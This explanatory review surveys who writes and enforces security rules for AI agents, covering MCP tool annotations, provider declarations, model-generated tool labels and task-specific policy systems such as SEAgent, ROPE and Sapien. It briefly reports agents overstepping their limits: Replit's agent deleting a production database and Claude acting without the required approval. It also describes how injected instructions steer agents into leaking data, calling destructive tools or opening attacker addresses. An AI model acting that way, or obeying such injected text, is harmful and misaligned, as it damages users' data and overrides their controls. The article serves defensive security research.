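Wang and colleagues count nine papers in which developers or administrators write the specification, but they name only eight, and eight is the number that fits their total of 13. With either count, the usual author is a developer or administrator, and few designs require a security expert.

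How reliably a rule is enforced often depends on whether a user or a developer wrote it. Users of Claude Code can write plain-language instructions in CLAUDE.md, but these rely on the model to follow them, so an injected instruction can override them. Developers more often write configuration files that a separate program enforces. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary users get the least reliable protection by default and can't get stronger protection without learning to program.

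Most of these rules concern which tools, commands or folders an agent may use. Rules about data are much rarer outside research. In eight of the papers, including those on FIDES and the calendar agent, people label data and tools for trust or confidentiality, either directly or through settings they control. None of the 21 products lets its users do this. Wang and colleagues doubt that the effort of labeling fully explains the gap, since products haven't adopted the schemes that need few labels either. They think labels don't match how people think about where data comes from. It may also be too early to tell, as all eight papers date from 2024 or later, and public documentation may not describe everything a product does internally.

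They also treat the products' reliance on human rules and approvals as a natural experiment that favors human involvement. But adoption is weak evidence of safety, because it doesn't show how many attacks get through. One of their own examples is Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database in July 2025. They attribute the accident to a configuration that gave the agent write access to live data during a development task, an example of how people, like models, can grant too much access.

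An expert's rule can also suit the organization but not the person using the agent. Michael and Roesner imagine a product that sends passport details only to recognized airlines. The rule is too strict for a customer who books through a specialist travel service and too loose for one who never wants to share a passport. They count FIDES and CaMeL, a system that gives different language models different tasks and privileges, as expert-specified because the designers of both fix the policy for all users. Wang and colleagues instead classify CaMeL as a system whose end users assign the labels, and consider it a strong assumption that users can say which tools to trust. Under either classification, somebody has to set the policy or the labels before the enforcer can work.

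Michael and Roesner therefore looked for systems that let individual users set permissions and found 21 proposals. Twelve try to spare users the work, for example by accepting plain language or predicting the policy from the request. None fully combines low user effort, formally grounded rules, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those only between sessions, so a mistake can stay in effect after somebody notices it.

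The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried in May and June 2026 did better on later changes, but not consistently. In Claude Cowork, an agent that works on the user's own files, the pair found no way within the app to withdraw access to a folder. The Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking even though the setting was "Needs approval", and in one case it created an email draft. Users therefore have to check both what they have permitted and what the setting means in practice.

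### What users do with rules of their own

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background are safer with rules they wrote themselves. Each of the 113 participants, all in the United States, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven served the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. No attacker was involved in the overreach.

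Yan compared three groups:

- Thirty-four people approved or refused every action.
- Forty-four people decided only on the ten actions that a language model had flagged, which included all seven overreaching ones.
- Thirty-five people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. During the day they decided only on actions for which their rule was "ask".

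The people who wrote rules had the weakest protection. They and their rules stopped about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided on every action and 54% in the group with the language model. After statistical adjustment, the rule writers were 20 percentage points behind the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They were 14.5 points behind the group with the language model, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant finish nearly all the required actions.

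Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision until the action came up, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". In this group, 148 overreaching actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them when the assistant asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. The assigned tasks never required reading private information, so a "never" rule would have stopped that kind of overreach without interfering with the tasks. Ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for it and 23 chose "ask", though they couldn't know beforehand what the tasks would require.

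Rules reduced the number of questions from 18 to about 11 per person, but they didn't reliably reduce the total time, because writing the rules also took time. The rule writers approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for the people who decided on everything, so fewer questions did not lead to more careful answers. Selection may explain part of the difference, since anyone strict enough to choose "never" wasn't asked about those actions and so had no chance to refuse them. Yan doesn't claim that writing rules made people more lenient.

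The measure of protection is debatable, because it counts every action outside the assigned tasks as a failure, even if the participant was happy with it. For example, 30 of the 34 people who decided on everything let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The stakes were also imaginary, and the four categories were broad. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, but the result was similar without them, though that left only 16 people in the group.

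The rules in this study also differ from a specification of data flows, because they govern actions, such as sending a message, regardless of where the message's contents came from. The study therefore can't show whether ordinary users could fill in a manifest, with or without a checklist. It does show that many people prefer to decide case by case, even when given a simple way to decide in advance. Yan suggests that the software could learn from those decisions and propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a recipient the user has approved several times while still asking about new ones.

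The result also matters for specifications that experts write. The confirmation tier in Doshi and colleagues' scheme leaves the hardest flows to the user, on the assumption that people will decide well if they are prompted only when a real loss is possible. In Yan's study, people approved between 40% and 67% of overreaching actions, depending on the group. An expert who places a flow in that tier should expect users to approve many overreaching requests.

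## The case for declarations by tool providers

Whoever installs a tool usually sees only its name, description and input schema, while the provider who built it also knows the code. For example, the provider knows whether a PDF converter runs on the user's machine or uploads the file. If the provider declared this once, everyone who installed the tool could use the declaration. The provider is also the first to know when an update changes what the tool does. Doshi and colleagues argue that the alternatives are weak, because labels take a lot of work to write by hand and are unreliable when a program infers them.

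Some facts are available only while a tool is running. In the GitHub attack, the server had information about which repositories were private when it returned their contents. A label on each result could have passed that information to an enforcer.

### The four hints in MCP

Since March 2025, MCP has let providers attach annotations to a tool. Besides a display title, Model Context Protocol defines four, each of them true or false:

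- readOnlyHint is true if the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false.
- destructiveHint is true if the tool may make destructive changes and false if it only adds things. The default is true.
- idempotentHint is true if repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect. The default is false.
- openWorldHint is true if the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does, and false if its domain is closed. The default is true.

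A tool without annotations therefore counts as one that changes things, may destroy them, and reaches the outside world. The second and third hints apply only to tools that aren't read-only.

The hints don't correspond well to the roles of source and sink. destructiveHint concerns damage, but a tool can leak data without damaging anything. The GitHub attack ended with a new pull request, which only adds something, so an honest provider could set the hint to false. idempotentHint helps an application decide whether to retry a failed call and is unrelated to data flow. openWorldHint is the closest match, since outsiders can supply hostile text and receive leaked data, but it doesn't distinguish receiving data from outsiders from sending data to them.

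The table shows accurate values for the tools in the salary example, assuming the company owns the files and the summarizer runs locally.

| Tool | Role | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_file | Source (confidential data) | true | not applicable | false |
| summarize | Transform | true | not applicable | false |
| fetch_url | Source (untrusted data) and sink | true | not applicable | true |
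| send_email | Sink | false | false | true |

read_file and summarize have identical values, although one of them returns salaries. None of the hints covers the confidentiality of what a tool returns.

The hints also don't indicate whether the content is trustworthy. The Model Context Protocol's guidance is to treat anything from outside as possibly untrusted, but "outside" can mean beyond the company's network or beyond one machine. A closed domain can also contain an attacker's text. The protocol's example of a closed domain is a memory tool, but Cai and colleagues count memory retrieval as an untrusted source.

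### Who may rely on the hints

When the annotations were still a proposal, MCP's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked what an application could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought that applications should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. In the adopted protocol, all annotations are called hints. Applications must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each application decides which servers to trust. The MCP project reported in March 2026 that most applications trust any server that somebody has installed.

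The protocol's July 2026 revision removed sessions and changed much of how applications and servers communicate, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to tool annotations. The current text still makes annotations optional and keeps the trust rule.

Contributors from GitHub and OpenAI have drafted a proposal, SEP-1913, to fill the gap. SEP-1913 would mark individual results as sensitive or private and keep the marks attached as the data moves, according to a note in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related proposal. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed SEP-1913 as a draft in April 2026. The group that the charter sets up can only make recommendations.

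### Required labels, and the value "unsure"

In January 2026, Doshi and colleagues proposed that MCP require labels instead of offering optional hints. Every server would have to label at least what each tool can do (read, write or execute, for example), whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is verified or untrusted.

Each label consists of a key and a value. In the calendar example, the server could label an event's title with confidentiality "private", and the email tool could have the capability "external_write". The enforcer would then block any flow from the title to the email. Another key, is_PII, records whether data is personally identifiable information, as "yes", "no" or "unsure". If the value is "unsure", the enforcer can ask the user to confirm before the data goes out.

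Answering "unsure" spares the provider a guess but passes the question to the user. A calendar server can't easily tell whether "lunch with A." is sensitive, so an honest provider might answer "unsure" for most titles. People in Yan's experiment approved many overreaching actions when asked, so frequent questions may not give much protection. A provider could also meet the requirement by answering "unsure" every time.

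The scheme allows any key, but off-the-shelf applications ignore keys they don't know, as described in the Model Context Protocol for custom metadata. Providers and application developers would therefore have to agree on a vocabulary, though a company that runs both the servers and the agent could start without waiting for others to agree. Doshi and colleagues have tested the idea only in their formal model, which takes the labels as given, so their work doesn't show how accurately providers would fill them in.

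### What providers declare today

Few providers use even the optional hints. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, ranked MCP servers found on GitHub by popularity and screened them by hand until they had 100. They connected to each server and recorded the tool metadata it returned. All 1,856 tools had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 325 (17.5%) had annotations.

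The share with useful hints may be lower, because an annotations field may contain nothing but a display title. The researchers checked whether providers used the field, not whether the values were correct. Only 7% of the plain-language descriptions mentioned security restrictions or warned against misuse, so they rarely supply the missing information.

Applications give providers little reason to improve their declarations. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 41 open-source programs that connect agents to MCP servers. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing by default, either because the program asks the user before a call anyway or because it ignores the mark. Only Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent, bases its decision on the annotations.

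Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if programs followed the hints. They paired 269 destructive tools with the 25 programs that people use directly. By default, 60.7% of the pairs require no human approval for the call. If every program asked for approval unless the provider had marked the tool as read-only or non-destructive, the figure would fall to 5.4%. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their providers had marked as safe.

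Missing annotations would then take up the user's time. Among tools that looked destructive but weren't, the application would ask for approval in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. These figures concern approval of single calls, not flows between tools, but a flow specification that relied on declarations would face the same trade-off, because missing declarations make the enforcer too strict and false ones let harmful calls through.

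### How often descriptions and code disagree

The best evidence on the accuracy of providers' statements concerns tool descriptions. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers found in MCP marketplaces. They could compare the description with the code for 17,030 of these tools.

Their program, DCIChecker, collects the tool's main function, the helper functions it calls up to three levels down, and sensitive operations such as network requests. It then prompts a language model twice, once to judge whether the code and the description agree and once to judge whether they disagree, because the wording of the question affects the answer. In a test on real tools, the first prompt alone found only 47% of the mismatches, while the second found them all but also raised many false alarms. When the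 two answers conflict, DCIChecker uses a third prompt to have the model weigh the reasons for each.

DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those it compared and 9.9% of all the tools extracted. At least one mismatch occurred on 35% of the servers. The researchers checked 200 tools that it had flagged and 200 that it had passed, and found 8 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. If those error rates held across the whole collection, the true share of mismatches would be closer to 13%, though this estimate is uncertain because it relies on only five missed cases.

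Many mismatches would not affect a flow specification. The most common kind, 35.4% of the total, is a description that promises features the code doesn't have. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data out, make up 24.8% of mismatches and occur in about 2.8% of the tools compared. The true share may be higher, because the researchers counted each case only under its main type.

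Two of their examples show how such a mismatch would cause errors in a specification. One tool is described as converting a "local" PDF file, but its code uploads the file to an external service. Someone who wrote the specification from that description would classify a sink as a transform. Another tool supposedly only echoes a message, but it appends a secret key from the server's settings, which makes it a source of confidential data. Jiang and colleagues had warned of such hidden additions. A language model that assigned roles from descriptions alone would make the same mistakes.

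The study did not examine annotations, so it gives no error rate for them. Providers might answer four yes-or-no questions more carefully than they write prose, or less carefully. Shi, Zhang and colleagues note that mismatches can arise without bad intent, such as when a developer changes the code and forgets to update the description. Annotations can go out of date in the same way.

### Reasons to believe a declaration

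A provider can also lie, because MCP does not prevent a server from marking a tool read-only and then deleting files. Defenders of provider declarations have several answers, but none covers every case.

One option is to accept declarations only from vetted providers. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, and that for other companies' tools it could restrict agents to trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels first. The mismatch study gives some support to vetting by server, since 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches. But a reputable vendor can still make an honest mistake in one tool.

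*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a cryptographic check in which the server publishes a short signed document stating the highest sensitivity level of data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the application verifies the signature against a fixed set of trusted keys. It also checks that the signer has the authority to vouch for that level and that the level is high enough for the planned use. After admitting the server, the application still allows only the tools on the operator's approved list.

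Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the system. His main example is the system's connection to Gmail, where the operator's list includes tools for searching mail and creating drafts. If an injected instruction leads the agent to call a tool named delete_everything, the application blocks the call before anything reaches Google. But Google publishes no signed document for this system, so the protection comes from the list, which the operator has to supply.

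The document's signature proves who vouched for the server but doesn't prove that the server behaves as promised. Metere states that the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing the tools it has been granted. The document also gives one clearance for the whole server, and clearances for individual tools are still future work, so an enforcer can't yet use the document to determine which tools are sources and which are sinks.

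Checking declarations against code addresses both mistakes and lies. Shi, Zhang and colleagues recommend that registries require evidence of such a check before they publish a tool. Ordinary security scanners are a poor substitute. Of 197 confirmed mismatches, DCIChecker found 192 and the best of the four scanners found 50, although the comparison favors DCIChecker because the researchers drew the sample from its own results. The check requires the source code, which a company connecting to someone else's remote server usually can't see, and the provider can change the code afterward.

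The deployer can sometimes enforce the declaration for a tool that runs locally. If the PDF converter has no network access, it can't upload the file, even if its code is written to do so. The Model Context Protocol recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a closed-off environment) for anyone who needs a guarantee.

An enforcer can also ask for evidence only when a declaration would lift a restriction. It can safely accept an unknown provider's declaration that a tool returns untrusted text or sends data out, because a false one could block legitimate work but not open a leak. MCP's cautious defaults fit this approach, provided that applications follow them.

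### What the provider cannot know

A correct declaration does not determine which flows to allow. The provider of a mail-search tool can state that the tool returns private messages and that strangers may have written them. But whether the tool is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do, such as post to a public website. The provider does not know this, because users routinely combine tools from several providers.

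Two deployers can also need opposite rules for the same tools. A payroll bureau may email salary tables to its clients every month, while the company in the salary example must not send its own outside the company. Both could use the same read_file and send_email, with identical and correct declarations. The rules differ because of the organizations' duties and who receives the mail, and a hazard analysis collects this kind of information.

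In a ChainCaps manifest, a provider could supply Exec (the effects a tool may have) and often Pass (the limit on its output). The company that holds the salary data has to supply Init, which states where that data may go.

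## The case for having language models label each tool

If a provider doesn't declare how data flows through a tool, a language model can write the missing specification entry from the tool's name, description and input schema. The entry applies to every task, so the deployer doesn't need a new specification for each request.

The main reason to have language models label tools is that there can be too many for experts to label by hand. Karunanithi mentions a commercial MCP gateway with a catalog of up to 3,616 tools. If an expert needed ten minutes for each, labeling them all would take about 600 hours, and some would need relabeling whenever providers changed their tools. Labeling with a model takes one short request per tool. Karunanithi sent 4,260 such requests in two experiments and got only three empty replies.

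### From a description to an entry

Labeling with a model takes four steps:

1. A program collects the tool's name and description, and often its parameters and return values.
2. The program puts them into a prompt that defines the possible labels. If the organization has a rule about where its data may go, the prompt can include it.
3. The model returns an entry in a fixed format, such as the tool's role and the channels that its output may enter.
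4. A person reviews the entry and corrects it before the enforcer uses it.

For read_file in the salary example, the model might return the role "source" and allow the tool's output to appear only on the user's screen. The tool's description usually reveals its role, but not the company's rule about channels.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, separate the two. Their enforcer, SEAgent, works with five labels for each tool:

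- Object is what the tool acts on: the local machine, an external service or a physical device.
- Action is read, write or execute.
- Sensitivity is the harm that the operation could do: low, moderate or high.
- Privacy is whether the output is general or personal.
- Integrity is whether the output is trusted or unfiltered, which means that it may contain an attacker's text.

A model proposes the labels, and people write flow rules that use them. One rule blocks any call to a tool that writes or executes with moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered output from an external tool may have influenced the call. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. To stop the salary leak, the model would only have to label read_file as a tool that can return such data, and the second rule would then block the email. When the company adds a payment tool,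 the model labels it and the first rule covers it without any change.

### How well a model agrees with people

Ji and colleagues tested this kind of labeling on InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks whose tools imitate services such as Gmail, Venmo and GitHub. They had human annotators and o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, label the tools independently, using the same descriptions, input parameters and output specifications. They report 80 tools, but their list of labels contains 79, and calculating with 79 reproduces the values they report.

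They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two annotators would get by luck. Let pₒ be the share of tools on which the annotators agree. Let pₑ be the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned the labels at random. Then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For integrity, the people marked 34 tools as trusted and 45 as unfiltered, while o1 marked 31 as trusted and 48 as unfiltered. They agreed on 76 of the 79 tools, or 96.2%. Random labels in the same proportions would agree on 51.5%, so

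κ = (0.962 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515) = 0.92.

| Label | Tools on which o1 and the people differed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 0 | 1.0000 |
| Action | 5 | 0.8884 |
| Sensitivity | 6 | 0.7670 |
| Privacy | 5 | 0.8723 |
| Integrity | 3 | 0.9217 |
| All labels together | 19 | 0.9456 |

Sensitivity has the lowest kappa, even with only one more disagreement than privacy. Most of the tools are highly sensitive, so labels would match by chance on 67% of them, and each disagreement lowers kappa more.

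The overall value of 0.9456 somewhat overstates the agreement because it pools the answers to all five questions. Two answers drawn at random from that pool seldom match, since one may be "high" and the other "read", and this lowers the agreement expected by chance to about 12%. In practice, no annotator would answer "read" to a question about sensitivity. The average of the values calculated separately for each question is 0.89, which is still high.

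For security, the direction of the model's errors matters more. o1 and the human labelers disagreed 14 times about sensitivity, privacy or integrity, and o1 chose the more restrictive label in 12 of them. For instance, o1 marked the output of a password search as unfiltered, while the human labelers marked it as trusted. The prompt told o1 to be cautious about calling anything trusted, which may partly explain this. Four of the five disagreements about actions were over whether a tool writes or executes, and SEAgent's rule on untrusted influence treats the two alike.

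The fifth disagreement was over WebBrowserNavigateTo, a tool that opens web pages. The people labeled it as executing with moderate sensitivity, but o1 labeled it as reading with low sensitivity. With o1's labels, the rule on untrusted influence would never block this tool, so an injected instruction could send the agent to any address. Ji and colleagues mention the danger of phishing. The address could also carry data out, as with fetch_url in the salary example, which makes the tool a sink that o1's labels missed.

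The human label isn't always better than the model's, though Ji and colleagues used it whenever the two differed. People marked the output of TerminalExecute, which runs commands on the user's machine, as general data. o1 marked it as personal, which seems right, since a command can print any file the user can open. With the human label, this output doesn't trigger the rule against emailing personal data.

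People can also disagree about the right label. In a test on ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised two false alarms, blocking the agent from recording health data or registering an appointment after it had used a Wikipedia tool labeled as unfiltered. Ji and colleagues suggest that a real deployment would mark Wikipedia as trusted. That would allow the tasks, but it would also let through text written by an attacker, since anyone can edit Wikipedia.

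Agreement with people also doesn't measure how many attacks the labels would stop. The mistake about WebBrowserNavigateTo barely affects kappa, yet an attacker who knows about it can aim every attack at that tool. SEAgent let no attack succeed on InjecAgent or AgentDojo, but it ran with labels that people had checked and corrected. To measure how much protection a model provides on its own, somebody would have to run the same attacks with its uncorrected labels.

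### Fifteen models and one company rule

With SEAgent's labels, people still decide which flows to allow. To test whether models can make that decision too, Karunanithi had fifteen of them write manifest entries for 28 tools. Twelve were small open models (3 to 14 billion parameters) that he ran locally. The other three were recent commercial models from Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

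Nineteen of the tools were confidential sources, such as a database query or a calendar reader. The rest were two public sources, five sinks and two transforms. In each request, the model saw the name and description of one tool. It had to state the tool's role and choose which of four channels could receive the tool's output: the user's display, internal email, temporary files and the open network.

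Karunanithi asked about every tool twice. The first prompt contained nothing else, and the second added the organization's rule:

- Data from local files may go to the display and to temporary files.
- Data from private databases, caches, uploaded documents and internal search may go only to the display.
- Calendar data may go to the display and into internal email.
- Public web data may go anywhere.

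The rule also told the models not to add a channel merely because it would be useful. Karunanithi then compared the answers with reference entries. He counted an excess if the model allowed a confidential source any channel that the reference does not, and an omission if it left out any channel that the reference allows. An entry can have both errors.

| Result | Description only | With the organization's rule |
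|---|---|---|
| Correct role, all models | 381 of 420 | 372 of 420 |
| Excess channels, all models | 182 of 285 | 99 of 285 |
| Missing channels, all models | 114 of 285 | 28 of 285 |
| Correct role, Claude models | 82 of 84 | 82 of 84 |
| Excess channels, Claude models | 27 of 57 | 0 of 57 |
| Missing channels, Claude models | 13 of 57 | 3 of 57 |

A correct role is weak evidence that the permitted flows are correct. The Claude models identified almost every role with or without the rule, but without it they allowed too much for nearly half of the confidential sources. Across all fifteen models, the rule cut excess permissions by almost half and missing ones by three quarters, while the number of correct roles fell slightly. A deployer who spot-checked only the roles would have found few errors in either set of entries.

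Without the rule, the models made errors partly because they had to guess it. The reference, for example, allows calendar entries to flow into internal email but not wiki search results. The same answers would score differently against another company's rule, so the first round measures how far the models' default answers differ from what one organization wants.

Some of those habits were fairly safe. Of the excess channels in the first round, 149 were internal email, 128 were temporary files, and only 23 were the open network. The Claude models never allowed the open network in either round. Even without the rule, their entries would have kept the data away from outside web addresses, though not always from colleagues who shouldn't see it.

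Putting the rule in the prompt makes the task much easier than the one most companies face. Each of the ten confidential sources that Karunanithi added to the nine from ChainCaps falls within one of the rule's categories, so the model only has to find the category and copy its channels. The Claude models' perfect score on excesses doesn't show how they would handle an export that combines calendar entries and database records, or a rule as vague as "treat client data with care".

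The small models differed widely, and size alone doesn't explain the differences. With the rule, Gemma 2 went from 13 excesses to none and Phi-4 from 15 to none, matching the Claude models. Phi-3.5 went from 8 to 16. OLMo 2 went from none to 15, but it had no excesses in the first round only because it returned an empty list for every source, which would have blocked all use of the data. Since errors are concentrated in certain models' labels, a catalog labeled by one model may contain many mistakes or hardly any.

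The rule also did not reduce the most dangerous error, which was opening the network for confidential data. The models made this error 23 times without the rule and 24 times with it, and two of the small models made all 24.

Karunanithi repeated the exercise with 114 real tools from the MCP servers of GitHub and three developer-software companies. The models saw the first sentence of each tool's description. He compared their decisions with rules that the developers of the OpenAPPA enforcer had written for the tools. Of the 114 tools, 93 return restricted data. The Claude models allowed too much in 165 of 279 decisions from descriptions alone, but in only 1 of 279 with a matching rule. Across all fifteen models, such decisions fell from 928 to 297 of 1,395.

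Errors that opened the network rose from 158 to 175, and for one small model, Llama 3.2, they rose from 5 to 84. A company that runs a small model to keep its tool list private therefore can't assume that a written rule will make the labels safer. It has to test the model with that rule in the prompt, on tools whose correct entries it already knows.

Such tests are at least easy to repeat for local models. When Karunanithi reran seven of these models with randomness switched off, they gave exactly the same answers. The Claude models don't offer that setting, so their results may change from one run to the next, and he asked each question only once.

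### Labels from the code

A model that labels tools from their descriptions alone will repeat the mistakes in them, as with the PDF converter that is described as local but uploads files. Human annotators who see the same description will probably make the same mistake, which raises kappa even though the label is wrong. One remedy is to show the model the tool's code.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to label functions for Origin, a program that helps an analyst find the function call through which malicious content entered an application. The labels distinguish functions that exchange data with external sources, such as users and web pages, from those that use internal ones, such as the application's memory or document store. Finding out where a function's data comes from is part of labeling a tool, but Origin's labels don't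 cover confidentiality. Origin is also meant mainly for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps, whereas a flow specification has to cover agents that choose their own.

Labeling by hand is slow. GPT-Researcher, an application that researches a question and writes a report, has 607 functions, and a developer would have to examine 353 of them. One function in Cai, Kim and Liu's examples calls execute(), a name that gives no information about the data. To establish that the source is internal, the developer has to trace a variable back to a database connection, work out from the preceding calls that execute() reads a table called chat_history, and confirm that the application uses this table as its memory.

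Cai, Kim and Liu give a language model the function's calls, the relevant code and rules for recognizing sources. The model returns a decision for each call, the reasons for it, the supporting lines of code, and a note of any missing information. The developer then checks this report instead of starting from nothing.

To test whether the reports help, the researchers recruited four people with different levels of experience. Each spent ten minutes labeling functions by hand and ten minutes checking the model's labels for other functions. The researchers varied the order and which set of 200 functions came with reports. All four worked 15% to 75% faster with the reports. Their accuracy ranged from 38.5% to 91.7% by hand and from 88.9% to 100% with the reports. The person who had been least accurate by hand improved by 50 percentage points but sped up the least.

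Four people are too few to give a reliable average. The accuracy score could also hide the most important errors, because it counts functions correctly left unlabeled, and most functions need no label. In the five applications that Cai, Kim and Liu studied, only 253 of 5,275 functions received a label. Someone who labeled nothing in those applications would be about 95% accurate but would miss every source.

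Even when a tool's code is available, it can show only where the tool uploads files, not whether the company has a contract with the service that receives them.

### What the reviewer has to check

If a person has to study every entry, much of the time the model saved is lost. The disagreements in Ji and colleagues' test suggest a shorter review that covers only the labels that lift a restriction. o1 gave low sensitivity to only 8 of the 79 tools, including WebBrowserNavigateTo. A reviewer who checked those eight would have caught the WebBrowserNavigateTo label, the most dangerous mistake, provided they knew that opening a page can also send data.

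This shortcut doesn't catch everything. In the other case where o1 chose the less restrictive label, it marked the output of a tool for updating Facebook profiles as general, and it gave the same label to 33 other tools. A reviewer would have to check all 34 to be sure of finding that one. A reviewer who has just accepted thirty correct entries may also accept the next one without much thought.

Karunanithi recommends treating generated manifests as untrusted until they have passed automatic checks against the organization's policy and the tools' actual behavior. One such check could run the PDF converter on a harmless file and record whether the converter contacts another machine. If it does, the label "transform" is wrong, even if it matches the tool's description and many annotators agreed with it.

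## The case for generating a specification from the task, written rules or past runs

An entry that a model writes once per tool applies to every task, so it has to allow whatever any task might need. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a banking agent that has to call send_money when the user asks for a refund to the person who sent money last week. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, any call to send_money is theft. A fixed rule that permits the call leaves the summary open to attack, and one that forbids it makes refunds impossible.

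A rule about data flows can take into account where the recipient's account number came from. But if send_money accepts only numbers that the user typed, the refund still fails, because the number is in the transaction history. If it accepts any number the agent has read, an attacker can plant one in an email. A specification written for a single request could allow only the flow that the request needs.

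Human experts cannot write specifications for every request, so a language model writes them. The model can work from the request, the organization's written rules or records of past agent runs.

### Adjusting a fixed table to the request

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, keep a fixed table and let a model change parts of it for each task. The table lists every tool that changes something or sends data out. It also marks the tool's sensitive parameters, through which an attacker's value could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. Claude Opus 4.8 drew up the table from the tool descriptions, and the researchers reviewed it. Each sensitive parameter has a default rule, usually one of these:

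- PROMPT admits only values from the user's request or the user's own account identity.
- SOURCED also admits values from a source that the user named, such as an email whose sender the platform has verified.
- RECORD admits values from the request and from the user's own records, such as past orders.
- EXPLICIT admits no value, which suits irreversible actions such as deleting a code repository.
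- FREE admits every value, for text that the agent has to compose.

Each task then takes three steps:

1. A model called the router reads the request, the table and the user's account details. It lists the sources that the user named and replaces any default that doesn't fit, for example by fixing the recipient to one address.
2. While the agent works, a program records the origin of everything it reads. The program relies on the platform's own data, such as the verified sender, and ignores what a text claims about itself.
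3. Before each call that changes something or sends data out, the enforcer checks every sensitive parameter, without using a model.

Let π(f, p) be the rule for parameter p of tool f in this task, and let Adm(π(f, p)) be the set of values that this rule admits at the time of the call. If the agent wants to pass the value xₚ, the enforcer allows the call only if

xₚ ∈ Adm(π(f, p)) for every sensitive parameter p.

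The rules stay the same throughout the task, but the sets grow as the agent reads more from accepted sources. In one test, the user says that Lily has emailed a link to a shared document and asks the agent to download it and email her a summary. The router names Lily and the shared drive as sources. After the agent reads Lily's email, the enforcer accepts the link and her address, neither of which was in the request.

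Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn. They combined its 60 user tasks with injections to make 560 attack cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. Without attacks, the agent completed 46.7% of the tasks undefended and 36.7% with ROPE. They also replaced the router with fixed policies, which directly tests the argument for task-specific rules.

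| Specification | Benign completion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every sensitive value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Default rules, the same for every task | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Default rules adjusted by the router | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Any value found in the environment is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |

The router recovered about half of the tasks lost under the fixed defaults, with almost no loss of security. The gain is seven tasks out of 60, with one small 2024 model as the agent. Opus 4.8, which served as the router, loosened only two default rules across all the tasks and tightened 16. Most of the gain therefore probably came from naming the right sources, which lets the existing rules accept more values.

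The gain also depended on a strong router. When each of three cheaper models replaced it, the agent completed between 20.0% and 23.3% of benign tasks, fewer than with the fixed defaults, and attack success rose to between 1.6% and 5.8%. Gemini 3 Flash, the least secure of the three, loosened 67 rules. An operator can tell the enforcer to ignore every change that loosens a default. This setting brought attack success back to zero for every router, but with the cheaper ones the agent then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of the tasks. For this agent, the fixed defaults alone were better than defaults adjusted by a weak model.

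Opus made few harmful mistakes. Across AgentDyn, AgentDojo and all the agent models, ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 of the harmless tasks that failed. In 83 of them, the legitimate value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. Another ten were mostly wording mismatches, such as when the agent had rephrased an event title. The router had set too strict a rule in only three.

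Of the 51 attacks that succeeded, 23 did harm through the agent's reply to the user, which involves no tool call. Another 21 did harm through the content of a permitted action, such as a phishing link in a message to the colleague the user had named. The other seven exploited requests that let untrusted text determine a sensitive value.

### Writing a whole specification for each task

In Sapien, a model writes the entire specification, without a table of defaults. The specification describes the permitted sequences of tool calls and can refer to the results of earlier calls. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then make a payment to Acme, and the amount must match an invoice on the list.

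The process has four steps:

1. A model reads the request and the tools' documentation and drafts a specification with its reasons.
2. In a second call, the model checks the draft against a list of common mistakes, such as leaving out a tool that the agent needs for reading.
3. The enforcer follows the agent's progress and blocks any call that doesn't continue a permitted sequence.
4. If the request refers to something still unknown, such as the tasks on a to-do list, the specification contains a gap. After the agent has fetched the list, the model writes the missing part.

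A specification may also contain a question for a second model, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. The answer can only add a restriction, so if an attacker fools the second model, the limits on tools and recipients still hold.

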